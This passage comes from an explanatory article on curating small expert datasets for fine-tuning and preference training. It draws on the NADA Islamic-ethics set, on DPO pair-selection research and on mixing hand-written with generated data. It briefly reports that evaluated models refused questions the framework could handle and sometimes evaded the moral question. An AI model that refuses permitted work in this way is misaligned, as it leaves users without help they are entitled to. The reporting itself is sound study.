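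For each prompt they kept, the scholars could write an answer from scratch, edit a model's answer or adapt material from outside sources. They tended to edit answers that had a useful structure and replace those with basic errors or missing distinctions. Their guidance was to explain their reasoning as well as state a conclusion, and to write more when a question was complex or contested.

For 543 of the demonstrations (19.5%), a scholar approved a model's answer without changing a word, and about 500 of these came from one team. Some of the answers counted as human-written also began as a model's text.

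Making the pairs took hardly any extra work, because the platform had logged every rejected answer. The project paired each rejected answer with the scholars' own answer to the same prompt, or with another model's answer if a scholar had found it satisfactory. If the invented charity's advisers tried the message about rent arrears on three models, rejected all three replies for moralising and wrote their own, that would produce three pairs. NADA has an average of 2.4 pairs per prompt, and experts wrote the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs.

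This method loses some of what the scholars recorded. It pairs adequate answers with inadequate ones, but never a great answer with an acceptable one.

### Review, exclusion and translation

Each team reviewed its own answers, and the team leads periodically read the other teams' work. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, also rated the answers for general qualities such as clarity and completeness. Answers with low ratings went back to the team lead, but Gemma was not used to judge whether answers fitted the framework.

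The reviewers dropped a small number of examples when they could not agree on the preferred answer or on whether the example fitted the framework. This makes the set more consistent. It also removes the questions that the framework's authors were unsure about, so a model trained on the set gets no examples of how to handle them.

One language model then corrected grammar and formatting, and a second translated the examples so that each exists in Arabic and English. Another tool searched for verses of the Qur'an and hadiths, which are reports of what Muhammad said and did, and replaced them with verified text. Each team checked 50 translations, which together made up about 5% of the set. A check of that size could easily miss a shift in nuance, and Sencar and colleagues list translation among the project's limitations.

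### What seven people thought to ask

Theological and religious questions make up 42.1% of the 2,546 distinct prompts, and political and social questions 16.1%. Women's rights and gender account for 10.4%, and bioethics and medicine for another 10.4%. The rest cover culture and lifestyle (6.9%), science and technology (4.0%), law and punishment (3.9%), the Prophet's life (3.2%) and economics and finance (3.1%). Only 79 prompts are about economics and finance, although Islamic law has many rules on lending.

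The three teams worked quite differently:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct prompts | 1,296 | 837 | 413 |
| Answers taken unchanged from a model | 0.2% | 47.3% | 9.5% |
| Prominent subjects | Politics and society (24%), bioethics and medicine (19%) | Theology and religion (56%) | Misconceptions about Islam (36%), the Prophet's life (17%) |
| Gemma's average rating, out of 5 | 4.90 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

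Sencar and colleagues also compared the prompts by meaning. On average, 79.6% of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours came from the same team, compared with 39.4% if the teams' prompts had been mixed at random. About 100 of Team 1's prompts form a cluster on the history and ideas of Zionism, and only Team 3 wrote much about the Prophet's life. Having three teams broadened the set, but seven other scholars would have produced a different one, and any subject that none of these seven thought to ask about is missing.

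### Failures, real questions or a list of rules

Choosing prompts that the models fail on saves expert time, because nobody writes an answer the models can already give. The idea predates today's chatbots. *Beat the AI* (2020) describes a reading-comprehension project that accepted only questions a model got wrong, and repeated this with three progressively stronger models.

Training on such questions can make a model worse at answering others. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write either ordinary questions or questions meant to defeat a model. Models trained on the questions meant to defeat a model usually did better on other questions of that kind, but worse on a varied collection from other sources. The models were older and the task was factual, so the result may not apply to conduct.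 It is still a reason to mix ordinary examples into a set built around a model's failures, as NADA's developers did.

Choosing examples from observed failures also depends on who looks for the failures. According to *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), even large sets that people collect this way miss many systematic failures. The paper proposes a method that sorts a model's failures into types and learns which types are most useful for retraining. This helps with choosing among known failures, but not with finding types that the search missed.

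Sampling real questions reveals uses and problems that experts might not think to test. In *Ansari*, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) describe an Islamic chatbot that has handled more than 140,000 conversations. They sorted a random 10,000 by hand and found that people wanted practical guidance about as often as they wanted to understand Islam. Users asked about anaesthesia during a fast and how to motivate a teenager who had stopped praying. Imams used the chatbot to draft sermons, and a few people wrote in grief or crisis. The most common complaints were that the chatbot got stuck in loops, gave wrong answers or did not answer the question. A scholar probing a model's moral reasoning would probably find few of these problems.

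Real messages also look different. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 322 student questions for a university's information chatbot with 1,851 that a language model had generated from the university's documents. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. One student wrote only "Timetable?". For 49% of the students' questions, no single document held the answer. These students were filling in a survey, but *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found similar brevity in the logs of a Danish system, where only 21.0% of 1,000 real queries were well-formed sentences. Experts who write careful, complete questions may therefore prepare a chatbot for messages it rarely gets.

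A random sample has the opposite weakness to a failure-led one. Experts spend time on questions the model already handles and see few rare but serious ones. If one enquiry in 200 to the invented charity hinted at self-harm, a random sample of 3,000 would include about 15 of them. Before launch, developers also have no logs to sample.

Writing prompts for each rule on a list guarantees examples of rare situations, as long as someone thought to include them. For *TeachingCoach* (2026), a chatbot that advises teachers, experts drew 36 rules from education resources. A language model then wrote conversations that each start from a teaching dilemma in which someone breaks one of the rules, and experts removed the poor ones. The dataset is generated and has over 400,000 training examples, but people writing by hand could work through a list of rules in the same way.

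The drawback is that a list contains its writers' assumptions. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) tested a health chatbot for women in Mumbai against OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. When a user asked whether breastfeeding in public was legal, the chatbot answered correctly for India and lost marks for not mentioning American law. Another user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??". The chatbot interpreted 48 as hours, but the criteria were based on it being the woman's age. Dey and colleagues, who worked with the chatbot's makers, picked these cases to illustrate the mismatch, so the cases don't show how common it is. But prompts written from such a list would have the same blind spots as the marking.

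Developers can combine these methods. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic AI platform whose developers grouped user-flagged answers into categories, turned the categories into templates and generated good and bad answers for each. Because users decide what counts as a failure, this approach misses mistakes that only an expert would notice. NADA catches more of those but has no record of what users find unhelpful. It would make sense for the invented charity to build most of its set by probing models with real enquiries, and to write examples from a list only for dangerous situations such as self-harm.

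### The experiment

Sencar and colleagues tested NADA on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, which had already had extra pretraining in Arabic and English. They used the Fanar 2.0 post-training recipe and trained three models:

- The baseline used the existing training data, without NADA.
- The second model added NADA's demonstrations to the supervised stage. Its preference stage was the same as the baseline's.
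- The third added NADA's demonstrations and its preference pairs, each at the corresponding stage.

The new examples made up about 0.1% of the 2.94 million demonstrations and 2.8% of the 195,000 preference pairs. The researchers mixed them in with the other data, rather than adding a separate stage at the end, to avoid giving them disproportionate emphasis. Developers can also choose to give a small set extra weight. The baseline had probably already received some relevant training, because Abbas and colleagues had included examples on cultural and religious norms in the original training data.

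After curation ended, each team lead wrote 50 test questions without checking whether models failed on them. None appeared word for word in the training data, but six closely rephrased a training prompt. Overall, the test questions were almost as similar to the nearest training prompt as the training prompts were to one another. The test therefore covers new questions on familiar topics.

The three leads then judged every pair of answers without knowing which model had written each one. They could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both had failed. Their instructions put factual correctness first and consistency with the framework second.

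| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline and demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline and demonstrations plus pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Demonstrations and demonstrations plus pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The demonstrations were a small share of the data, but they made a large and statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). The pairs added a further gain, though it was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

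The demonstrations helped more on some teams' questions than on others. The judges preferred the model trained with them by 80.0% to 6.7% on Team 1's questions, 40.7% to 16.0% on Team 3's, and 33.3% to 20.7% on Team 2's, where the difference was not significant. Team 2 had taken almost half its answers unchanged from models, and a model may have less to learn from answers that other models already give. This explanation is only a guess, because the teams also differed in subject matter and in how much they wrote.

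### Side effects and remaining failures

The pairs seem to have spoiled some answers. Sencar and colleagues took the questions on which a judge had failed both the baseline and the model trained with pairs, and checked how the model trained only on demonstrations had done. Team 2's lead had failed both models on about 21 questions, and the demonstrations-only model beat the baseline on 6 of them. For Team 3's lead, it beat the baseline on 10 of 16. For Team 1's lead, it mostly failed too. Some of these differences may just reflect judges changing their minds between readings.

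The model with NADA's demonstrations kept its general abilities, scoring within 1.3 points of the baseline on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in Arabic and English. On a test of Islamic knowledge it scored 74.0%, against 74.2% for the baseline, which fits the view that small sets change behaviour more than knowledge.

These benchmarks cannot show whether the model's behaviour changed where it should not have. They measure the probability the model assigns to the right option, and the model never writes an answer. If it had begun to give long or religious replies to everyday requests, the scores might not have changed.

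The judges did see something like this in the test answers, though Sencar and colleagues do not attribute it to any particular training data. Some answers brought up Islam when the question was general, or spoke as if the chatbot itself were a believer. Others oversimplified, for instance by treating a historical practice as a religious teaching. On questions where scholars differ, some answers sounded certain, while others dwelt on the disagreement and never reached a view that the framework supported. Some answers were fluent and inoffensive but avoided the moral question, and the models also refused to answer some questions that the framework could handle.

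### How far to trust the judges

The judges had helped to write the framework, supervised the curation and written the test questions. This qualifies them to say whether an answer fits the framework, but it makes the test somewhat circular. The result shows that training moved the model towards what these three scholars wanted. The project did not test whether other Islamic scholars or ordinary users would prefer its answers.

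There is little sign that the judges favoured their own questions. Team 1's lead preferred the model trained with demonstrations far more often on Team 1's questions than on the others, but the other two leads preferred it on Team 1's questions even more often, in 94% and 82% of cases.

The judges often disagreed about individual answers. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.142 overall, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One reason is that the judges had different standards. When comparing the baseline with the model trained on demonstrations, Team 1's lead failed both answers 32% of the time, while the other two judges did so about 6% of the time. All three still preferred the trained model by a wide margin, so the overall preference for it is fairly reliable.

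The judges agreed less when comparing the two trained models, and kappa fell to 0.036. Team 2's lead preferred the model with the pairs by 37.3% to 24.0%, and Team 3's lead by 36.7% to 28.0%. Team 1's lead chose the two models almost equally often, at 10.0% to 10.7%. The direction was therefore not consistent across all three judges, although Sencar and colleagues describe it as consistent.

Length is a more serious problem. The average answer grew from 152 words in the baseline to 340 with the demonstrations. The paper reports this as about 2.7 times as long, but these averages give 2.2. The model with the demonstrations wrote the longer answer on 79% of the questions and won 78% of the judgements that named a winner. A judge who always picked the longer answer would have produced about the same win rate. But the correlation between extra length and winning was moderate (r = 0.355), so the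 judges were probably not just rewarding length, though length may account for part of the gain.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, warns that rubric scores similarly tend to favour longer answers unless researchers adjust for length. Some of the extra length in NADA's answers was intended, since its principles call for context and an account of differing views. The extra length also weakened the blinding, because a judge who had spent a year on such answers could often have guessed which model wrote the longer one.

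Another comparison model could have helped separate these effects. The PALMS researchers also trained GPT-3 models on good prose that took no particular position. Similarly, NADA's developers could have trained a model on 2,782 answers that were equally long and careful but did not follow the framework. If the judges had liked that model almost as much, length and polish would explain most of the gain.

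### Why the pairs may have added so little

Sencar and colleagues do not explain the weak result for the pairs. The explanations below are inferences from how they built the pairs and from other experiments.

The most likely reason is that the preference set largely repeated the demonstration set. All of its prompts also appear there, and most of its preferred answers are expert answers that the model had probably already learned to imitate. Only the rejected answers were new. Pan and colleagues found that a larger contrast within pairs helps mainly because it tends to come with better preferred answers, and here those were no better than the demonstrations.

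Feng and Yang tested an extreme case. Their task was to spot questions with the same meaning, and they built each preference pair from the correct label and the wrong one, so the pairs added no information beyond the correct labels. Preference training raised accuracy from 89.87% to 90.05%.

Reusing prompts probably isn't the whole explanation. *Tulu 3* (2024), on the post-training of a family of open models, reports that new prompts worked only slightly better in DPO than prompts from the supervised stage, and that a mixture of both worked best. NADA also reuses prompts within the preference set, with an average of 2.4 pairs per prompt. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, reports that adding pairs by repeating prompts slightly lowered performance.

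The rejected answers may also have been a poor match for the model. They came from models on the scholars' platform, before any training on NADA. After learning from the demonstrations, the new model may seldom have produced such answers, so training against them would have corrected few of its remaining mistakes. And since the pairs only contrast adequate answers with inadequate ones, a model that already gave adequate answers could learn little from them.

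The settings of the preference stage may also have limited the effect. Its learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, was 15 times lower than in the supervised stage, and 97% of the pairs were unrelated to NADA.

The pairs may also have helped more than the test could detect. The judges called a tie in over a third of cases, and no verdict had a majority on a quarter of the questions. Average answer length hardly differed between the two trained models, but the longest answer fell from 2,188 words to 913 with the pairs, which suggests that the pairs curbed some of the most rambling replies.

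No model in the experiment was trained on NADA's pairs without its demonstrations, so the pairs might have achieved more on their own. The invented charity has only pairs, but it could use the preferred answers to 2,000 of its enquiries as demonstrations and keep the other 1,000 enquiries for preference training. After training the chatbot on the demonstrations, its advisers could run it on those 1,000 enquiries and use the answers they disliked as the rejected ones. The pairs would then include both situations new to the chatbot and its current mistakes.

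## Which examples are worth a person's time

A chatbot can write answers much faster than an expert can read them. If the invented charity's chatbot wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 enquiries, there would be 28 possible pairs per enquiry, or 28,000 in all. At two minutes a pair, the advisers would need more than 900 hours to compare them. NADA's scholars limited their work by keeping only prompts on which a model failed. A program can also score the pairs and pass on only the highest-ranked ones.

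Researchers use such rankings for three different tasks:

- Choosing what to label: nobody has compared the answers yet, and the program picks the pairs that people will see. This is called active selection.
- Choosing which labelled pairs to keep: people or models have already done the labelling, and the program picks the pairs for training. This saves computing time but no reading.
- Constructing pairs: the chatbot writes many answers to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program decides which two to put together.

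### Two measures and four invented pairs

The external reward margin is a reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. The DPO implicit reward gap needs no reward model. It is the margin from the DPO loss, computed here for a model already trained with DPO.

A large positive gap means the model has already learned to favour the preferred answer. A gap near zero means training has not taught it to tell the two answers apart, and a negative gap means it has moved towards the rejected one. Until someone labels a pair, there is no record of which answer is y_w, so the program can use only the gap's absolute value.

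Here are four pairs from the invented charity, with invented scores:

| Enquiry | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | External margin | Implicit gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two months behind with the rent | Asks about a formal notice | Moralises, then gives eight tips | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| A letter from bailiffs | Asks what the debt is for | Gives advice that fits only some debts | 2.5 | 0.3 |
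| Money owed to a brother | Asks one short question | Sets out a long, friendly repayment plan | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| "I can't see a way out any more" | Asks if the person is safe and offers an adviser | Kindly explains repayment options | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Ranking the pairs by widest external margin gives the order rent, bailiffs, "no way out", brother, while ranking them by lowest implicit gap gives brother, bailiffs, "no way out", rent. The "no way out" pair, which hints at self-harm, comes third both times, so the charity would lose it under either ranking if it could keep only two pairs. The reward model scored both answers in that pair highly because both are kind, and the model that supplied the implicit gap had already learned to prefer the safe one, though the charity's own chatbot may not have.

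*Less is More* (2025) found that the two measures correlate only weakly on real pairs, with some pairs scoring high on one and strongly negative on the other. But implicit gaps from two models of different sizes agreed closely.

### Keeping the pairs with the lowest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the 10% of labelled pairs with the lowest implicit reward gaps. They reasoned from the DPO loss, which gives a pair less weight as its gap grows. They measured the gaps with one model, based on Llama-3-8B, and used the selected pairs to train other models.

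Qi and colleagues trained reward models on a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic and tested how often each model scored the better of two answers higher. The model trained on the selected 10% scored 0.7052, against 0.6798 for a random 10% and 0.7108 for the whole set. Selection therefore recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost by training on a random 10% instead of the whole set. They give no margin of error for these scores.

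Their other results are more mixed. On Skywork, a set of 77,000 automatically labelled pairs, the selected tenth scored 0.7588 overall and the random tenth 0.7189. But on the test's reasoning questions, the selected tenth scored 0.6138, slightly below the random tenth and far below the full set's 0.8350. When they trained chatbots with DPO, selection beat random sampling by about one percentage point on AlpacaEval 2 for all four main datasets. With Skywork, even the random tenth produced a better chatbot than the full set.

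I would not use this method to shrink a hand-selected set. A tenth of the smallest of those four datasets is about 6,000 pairs, twice the invented charity's whole collection. With 5% of the largest dataset, or about 19,000 pairs, the reward model scored 0.6283, compared with 0.7056 with 10%, possibly because the ranking puts negative gaps first. Those are the pairs whose labels disagree with the measuring model's scores, and some of those labels will be wrong.

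The method also saves computing time, whereas a small project needs to save the time people spend reading pairs. On Skywork, ranking, selection and training took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset. But every pair already had a label, so the method did not reduce the amount people had to read.

### Building pairs from 200 answers

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, had models write 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. The usual practice is to pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. This worked well with five answers per prompt, but with more, the trained models stopped improving or got worse.

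To find a better rule, they picked seven answers to each prompt by score: the lowest, the highest, the one nearest the mean (μ), and those nearest to one and two standard deviations (σ) above and below it. Seven answers make 21 possible pairings. They trained four models on each pairing, 84 in all, and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, adjusting for answer length.

Pairs whose answers were well separated in score did best. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 48.18% when the preferred answer scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one two below. The usual method of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gave a win rate about three points lower. When the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above, the win rate was 34.63%. Even the poor pairings didn't make any model worse than it was before DPO.

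The extreme pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best chatbot, which Xiao and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting. They suggest pairing the best of all the available answers, as the preferred one, with the worst of five random answers, as the rejected one. This method relies entirely on the reward model, since an adviser would not have time to read 200 replies to one enquiry.

### Wide margins and small gaps together

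Qi and colleagues favour pairs with a small implicit gap, while Xiao and colleagues favour pairs with a wide external margin. The gap estimates how far a model has already learned the difference between two answers, and the margin estimates how much better one answer is. A pair can meet both criteria, like the invented one about bailiffs, when one answer is clearly better but the model has not yet learned the difference.

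Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the measures by subtracting the size of the implicit gap from the size of the external margin. The bailiff pair scores 2.2, the rent pair 1.0, the brother pair −0.5 and the "no way out" pair −1.6. They trained Llama and Gemma models on the top 40% of a dataset ranked by each measure, and the combined score gave the best results.

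The scoring method ignores plus and minus signs to guard against errors by the reward model. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Keeping the signs would give that pair a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the average. Ignoring them gives 0.7, which is below average, so the pair ranks lower.

That safeguard suits labels that came from a reward model. When advisers label the pairs, one that the chatbot gets confidently wrong may show the habit they want to correct, but the combined score would rank that pair lower too. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that selection methods tend to treat quality as a property of the pair, regardless of the model being trained.

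The two findings partly conflict, because nearly identical answers have a small margin and usually a small gap as well. Selecting only for small gaps will therefore pick many nearly identical pairs. To test the effect of such pairs, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings, which a language model had assigned, and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Results got worse as the differences shrank. In about half the pairs in the full set, the ratings differ by less than one point.

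But the preferred answers in those close pairs were useful as demonstrations. Pang and colleagues got better results by using DPO for the clear pairs and then SFT for the close ones. If the invented charity's advisers hesitated between two good answers, they could likewise keep the better one as a demonstration.

### Choosing what to label

Active selection is the only one of the three tasks that directly saves experts' time. Early results were encouraging. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had a model based on Llama-3-8B write eight answers to each prompt, then used its implicit gaps to choose which pairs to label. Pairs with the smallest gaps worked better than random pairs, and pairs with the largest gaps worked worse. Doing more of the labelling in early rounds than in late ones also gave slightly better results, as judged by GPT-4.

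A reward model labelled the pairs instead of human annotators. On the small-gap pairs, the language model correctly guessed which answer would win only about 55% of the time, so the labels were informative. But if a pair is close because the answers are nearly alike, people will also find it hard to judge, so the use of a reward model matters more than usual here. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every pair as equally costly to label.

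*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) reports a broader test of how to choose pairs of answers for labelling. It trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. At each step, the model in training wrote several answers to each prompt in a batch, a judge labelled some of the pairs, and DPO updated the model. One version chose the pairs at random. The active version first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward between the two answers. Both versions used the same number of labels.

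The judges ranged from a weak older reward model, DeBERTa, to a strong one, Skywork-Reward, a safety-focused one, Beaver, and three sizes of GPT-5. Win rates are against the model before DPO, averaged over three runs:

| Goal | Judge | Model | Random | Active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
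| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Skywork-Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Random selection did at least as well as active selection in most settings, and clearly better with the GPT-5 judges. Oh and colleagues think this is because answers from the model's current version are already varied and relevant, so a random sample of them is informative. Each round of labelling and training also took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection.

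The last row is an exception, though results varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise. Some runs with random selection collapsed. Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on standard capability tests with random selection and none with active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may protect fragile models. But with general instructions and the DeBERTa judge, the active version of Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points, while the random version gained 1.1.

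These collapses also show that win rate can be a poor measure of answer quality. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as judge, the win rate rose above 70% while the answers shrank from about 206 characters to zero.

The study tested only one active rule, which prefers large implicit gaps. Yang and colleagues had already found that rule worse than random selection, so the study doesn't rule out better ones. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest counterexample in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected answers from 30 models and trained a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty. For each prompt, the program picked two answers that could plausibly differ a lot in quality, and an LLM judge compared them. With as little as a sixth of the labels, the resulting data matched or beat data from standard methods.

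The pool of answers probably explains much of the difference. Thirty models produce both good and bad answers to the same prompt, so a selection rule can find pairs that differ widely, while one small model's answers tend to resemble each other. The method also overlaps with constructing pairs, because when the program can already predict which answer will win, much of the benefit comes from pairing the two answers, and the label mostly confirms the prediction.

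None of these three studies used human annotators. Two studies that did, on quite different tasks, found no dependable benefit from active selection. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tried four selection rules for detecting hate speech on TikTok, and none reliably beat random sampling with either human or model labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated control tasks and found that no method did better with active selection than without it once the labels came from crowd workers.

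For a team with human experts, three more minutes on a graphics processor cost little compared with an hour of an adviser's time, so even a modest saving in labels would pay for them. But in most of these tests, active selection saved no labels and so did not repay its cost. The invented charity should start with a random sample of its enquiries and adopt a selection rule only if it beats that sample on the charity's own test questions.

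### What an audit of open datasets found

A team short of examples may want to borrow pairs from public collections, and scores can help check them. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) audited five open preference sets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a set about code. A language model labelled every prompt by task type and quality, and a reward model scored both answers.

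In the four sets that were not just about code, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the remaining labels may still be correct, since reward models make mistakes and some of the answers were almost identical. But a developer who reuses these pairs should expect many doubtful ones.

The sets also contain little of the training data a specialised chatbot needs. Requests for information were the largest category in all four, at 37–51%. Role-playing, brainstorming, planning and editing accounted for only 2–6% each.

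Djuhera and colleagues then built a better mixture from the five sets. They first kept only pairs with good prompts, high-scoring preferred answers and labels that matched the reward model's scores. The resulting 170,000 pairs did slightly better than TuluDPO on average but worse at following instructions and writing code. The filter had removed too many requests for information and reasoning tasks. They added back 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, then 3,000 on information and reasoning with prompts of only average quality. The final set was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on average for all eight models tested.

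### What scores miss

Those 3,000 pairs had looked mediocre when judged one at a time, but they were valuable because they supplied what the rest of the set lacked. A score for a single pair cannot measure that, or show whether the next hundred pairs in the ranking would all teach the model the same thing.

These scores also don't measure consequences. A pair with a slightly clumsy answer about a store card may have the same margin as a pair in which one answer misses a hint of suicide. Random sampling can also miss rare cases. If 15 of the invented charity's 3,000 pairs concerned self-harm, a random tenth would contain one or two of them on average, and about one time in five it would contain none. The advisers should therefore set those pairs aside before any ranking or sampling, and decide for themselves how many to include in the final set.

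A reward model trained on general preferences may also give low scores to the behaviour the experts are trying to teach. In the invented pair about the brother, it scored a long, friendly plan above the short question that the advisers wanted. Filtering out every pair where its scores contradict the experts' choice would remove some labelling mistakes, but also many of the examples that make the chatbot different from a general one.

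Such disagreements are a better guide to what people should reread. If the reward model's rankings contradicted 20–30% of the invented charity's labels, as they did in the open sets, the advisers would have 600 to 900 pairs to check. They could start with the pairs where the chatbot's implicit gap also contradicts the label, correct any mistakes, and keep the pairs where they still disagree with both models.

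## Mixing hand-selected and generated data

Once a team has chosen its pairs, it has to decide how to train on them alongside its other data. Language models write and label examples so cheaply that the other data usually outnumber the hand-selected set many times over. Suppose the invented charity combines its 3,000 pairs with 197,000 generated ones. Training uses batches of 64 pairs and updates the chatbot's weights after each batch. On average, about one pair in each batch comes from the advisers, and more than a third of the batches contain none of their pairs.

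The charity can change this by counting each of its own pairs several times, which is called up-weighting. If it counts n hand-selected pairs w times each and adds m generated pairs, then:

hand-selected share = wn / (wn + m)

Counting each of the charity's pairs ten times makes their share of the data 30,000 / (30,000 + 197,000), or about 13%. For them to make up half the data, the charity would have to count each pair about 66 times. It could also train on the generated pairs first and its own pairs last.

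| Arrangement | Hand-selected share | Hand-selected pairs per batch | Uses of each pair in one pass | Batches in one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mixture | 1.5% | about 1 | 1 | 3,125 |
| Up-weighted ten times | 13% | 8 or 9 | 10 | 3,547 |
| Final stage on the 3,000 alone | 100% | 64 | 1 | 47, after 3,078 on generated data |

These shares can understate how much the advisers' pairs influence the chatbot. The DPO loss gives less weight to pairs the model has already learned, so a pair with a rare lesson that is still at a margin of 0 gets about ten times the weight of a pair with a common lesson that has reached a margin of 3. The extra weight helps only if the generated pairs don't train the model to do the opposite of what the advisers chose. If the generated labels favour long lists of tips, for example, those pairs outnumber the advisers' pairs by 66 to one.

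In supervised fine-tuning, hand-selected examples can have less influence than their share of the data suggests, because many training programs average the loss over all the tokens in a batch. A 40-token question then counts for a tenth as much as a 400-token answer. If all the charity's answers had 40 tokens and all the generated ones had 400, the charity's 1.5% of the examples would supply about 0.15% of the training signal.

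### What each arrangement can damage

When all the data goes into a single training mixture, the main risk is that the good examples are diluted. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) blame dilution for a setback in building a companion chatbot for Chinese users. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on generated dialogues, dialogues that pairs of people had written over four or five days, and public data on mathematics, code and general instructions. Role-play dominated the mixture, and good companionship dialogues made up only 4.45% of it.

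After this training, the model's score on a private test of conversational basics, such as remembering what the user had said, fell from 45.45 to 29.09. On a test of empathy, an LLM judge preferred the original model's answers in 64.8% of comparisons. But the model's score for human-likeness on a public role-play benchmark rose from 2.85 to 3.08, so it had apparently learned what most of its data taught. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a richer mixture, so their explanation is untested. Later reinforcement learning used reward models for empathy and human-likeness. It raised empathy above the original model's level, but the score for conversational basics recovered only to 34.55.

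A low share does not always lead to this. NADA's demonstrations had a large effect at about 0.1% of their mixture. This may be because role-play covers the same kind of situation as companionship but teaches a conflicting way to respond, while most of the other data in NADA's mixture concerned different things. The invented charity should therefore worry more about 5,000 generated pairs on personal finance that reward instant advice than about 100,000 on cooking or code.

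Up-weighting reduces dilution but makes memorising more likely. If the charity counts each pair ten times and trains for two passes, the chatbot is trained on each answer 20 times. It might then learn to ask about a formal notice whenever someone mentions rent, even if the person has already described the notice. Feng and Yang's experiment with paraphrased questions is consistent with this, since more passes over fewer examples worked less well. Two or three seems a safer starting weight than ten.

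A final training stage can make the model lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Capability Preservation*, observed this on a large scale when they turned Ling-Lite, a general model from Ant Group, into a reasoning model. They first fine-tuned it on 2.59 million examples of mathematics, code and science. Its average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 44.4 to 66.0, but its average on four tests of instruction following, tool use and knowledge fell from 76.0 to 42.9.

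They repaired most of the damage with another supervised stage that mixed 340,000 general examples with 550,000 of the reasoning examples. The general average returned to 70.5 and the reasoning average stayed at 66.2. But the score on the knowledge test MMLU, which had already dropped from 71.2 to 64.4, fell further to 62.8.

A final stage of 47 batches changes a model far less than millions of examples do, and DPO also penalises drift from the reference model. But the remedy should work for small sets too. The charity could add 3,000 of the generated pairs to its last stage, and half of every batch would still come from the advisers' work.

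### The mixture behind LearnLM-Tutor

Google's work on a tutoring chatbot gives an early account of what each kind of data contributes. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, describe LearnLM-Tutor, which they trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. They used five types of data:

- **Human tutoring:** text chats between paid learners and educators. The quality was uneven, and the chats included remarks such as "looks like our time is up".
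- **AI role-play:** conversations in which language models played both the tutor and the learner. Researchers filtered and edited them by hand.
- **Mathematics dialogues:** word problems with step-by-step solutions written by people, which a language model turned into conversations.
- **Golden conversations:** a small number of dialogues that teachers helped to write, following a rubric that set the lesson, the learner and the behaviours to demonstrate. A language model suggested snippets and some of the tutor's replies, which people then edited.
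- **Safety examples:** data made specifically for teaching.

The team trained five successive models, M0 to M4. The last of them is LearnLM-Tutor.

| Model | Human tutoring | AI role-play | Mathematics dialogues | Golden conversations | Safety | Base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M0 | yes | no | no | no | no | PaLM 2 |
| M1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | PaLM 2 |
| M2 | no | yes | yes | 10% of them | no | PaLM 2 |
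| M3 | no | yes | yes | all | 90% | PaLM 2 |
| M4 | no | yes | yes | all, at double weight | all | Gemini 1.0 |

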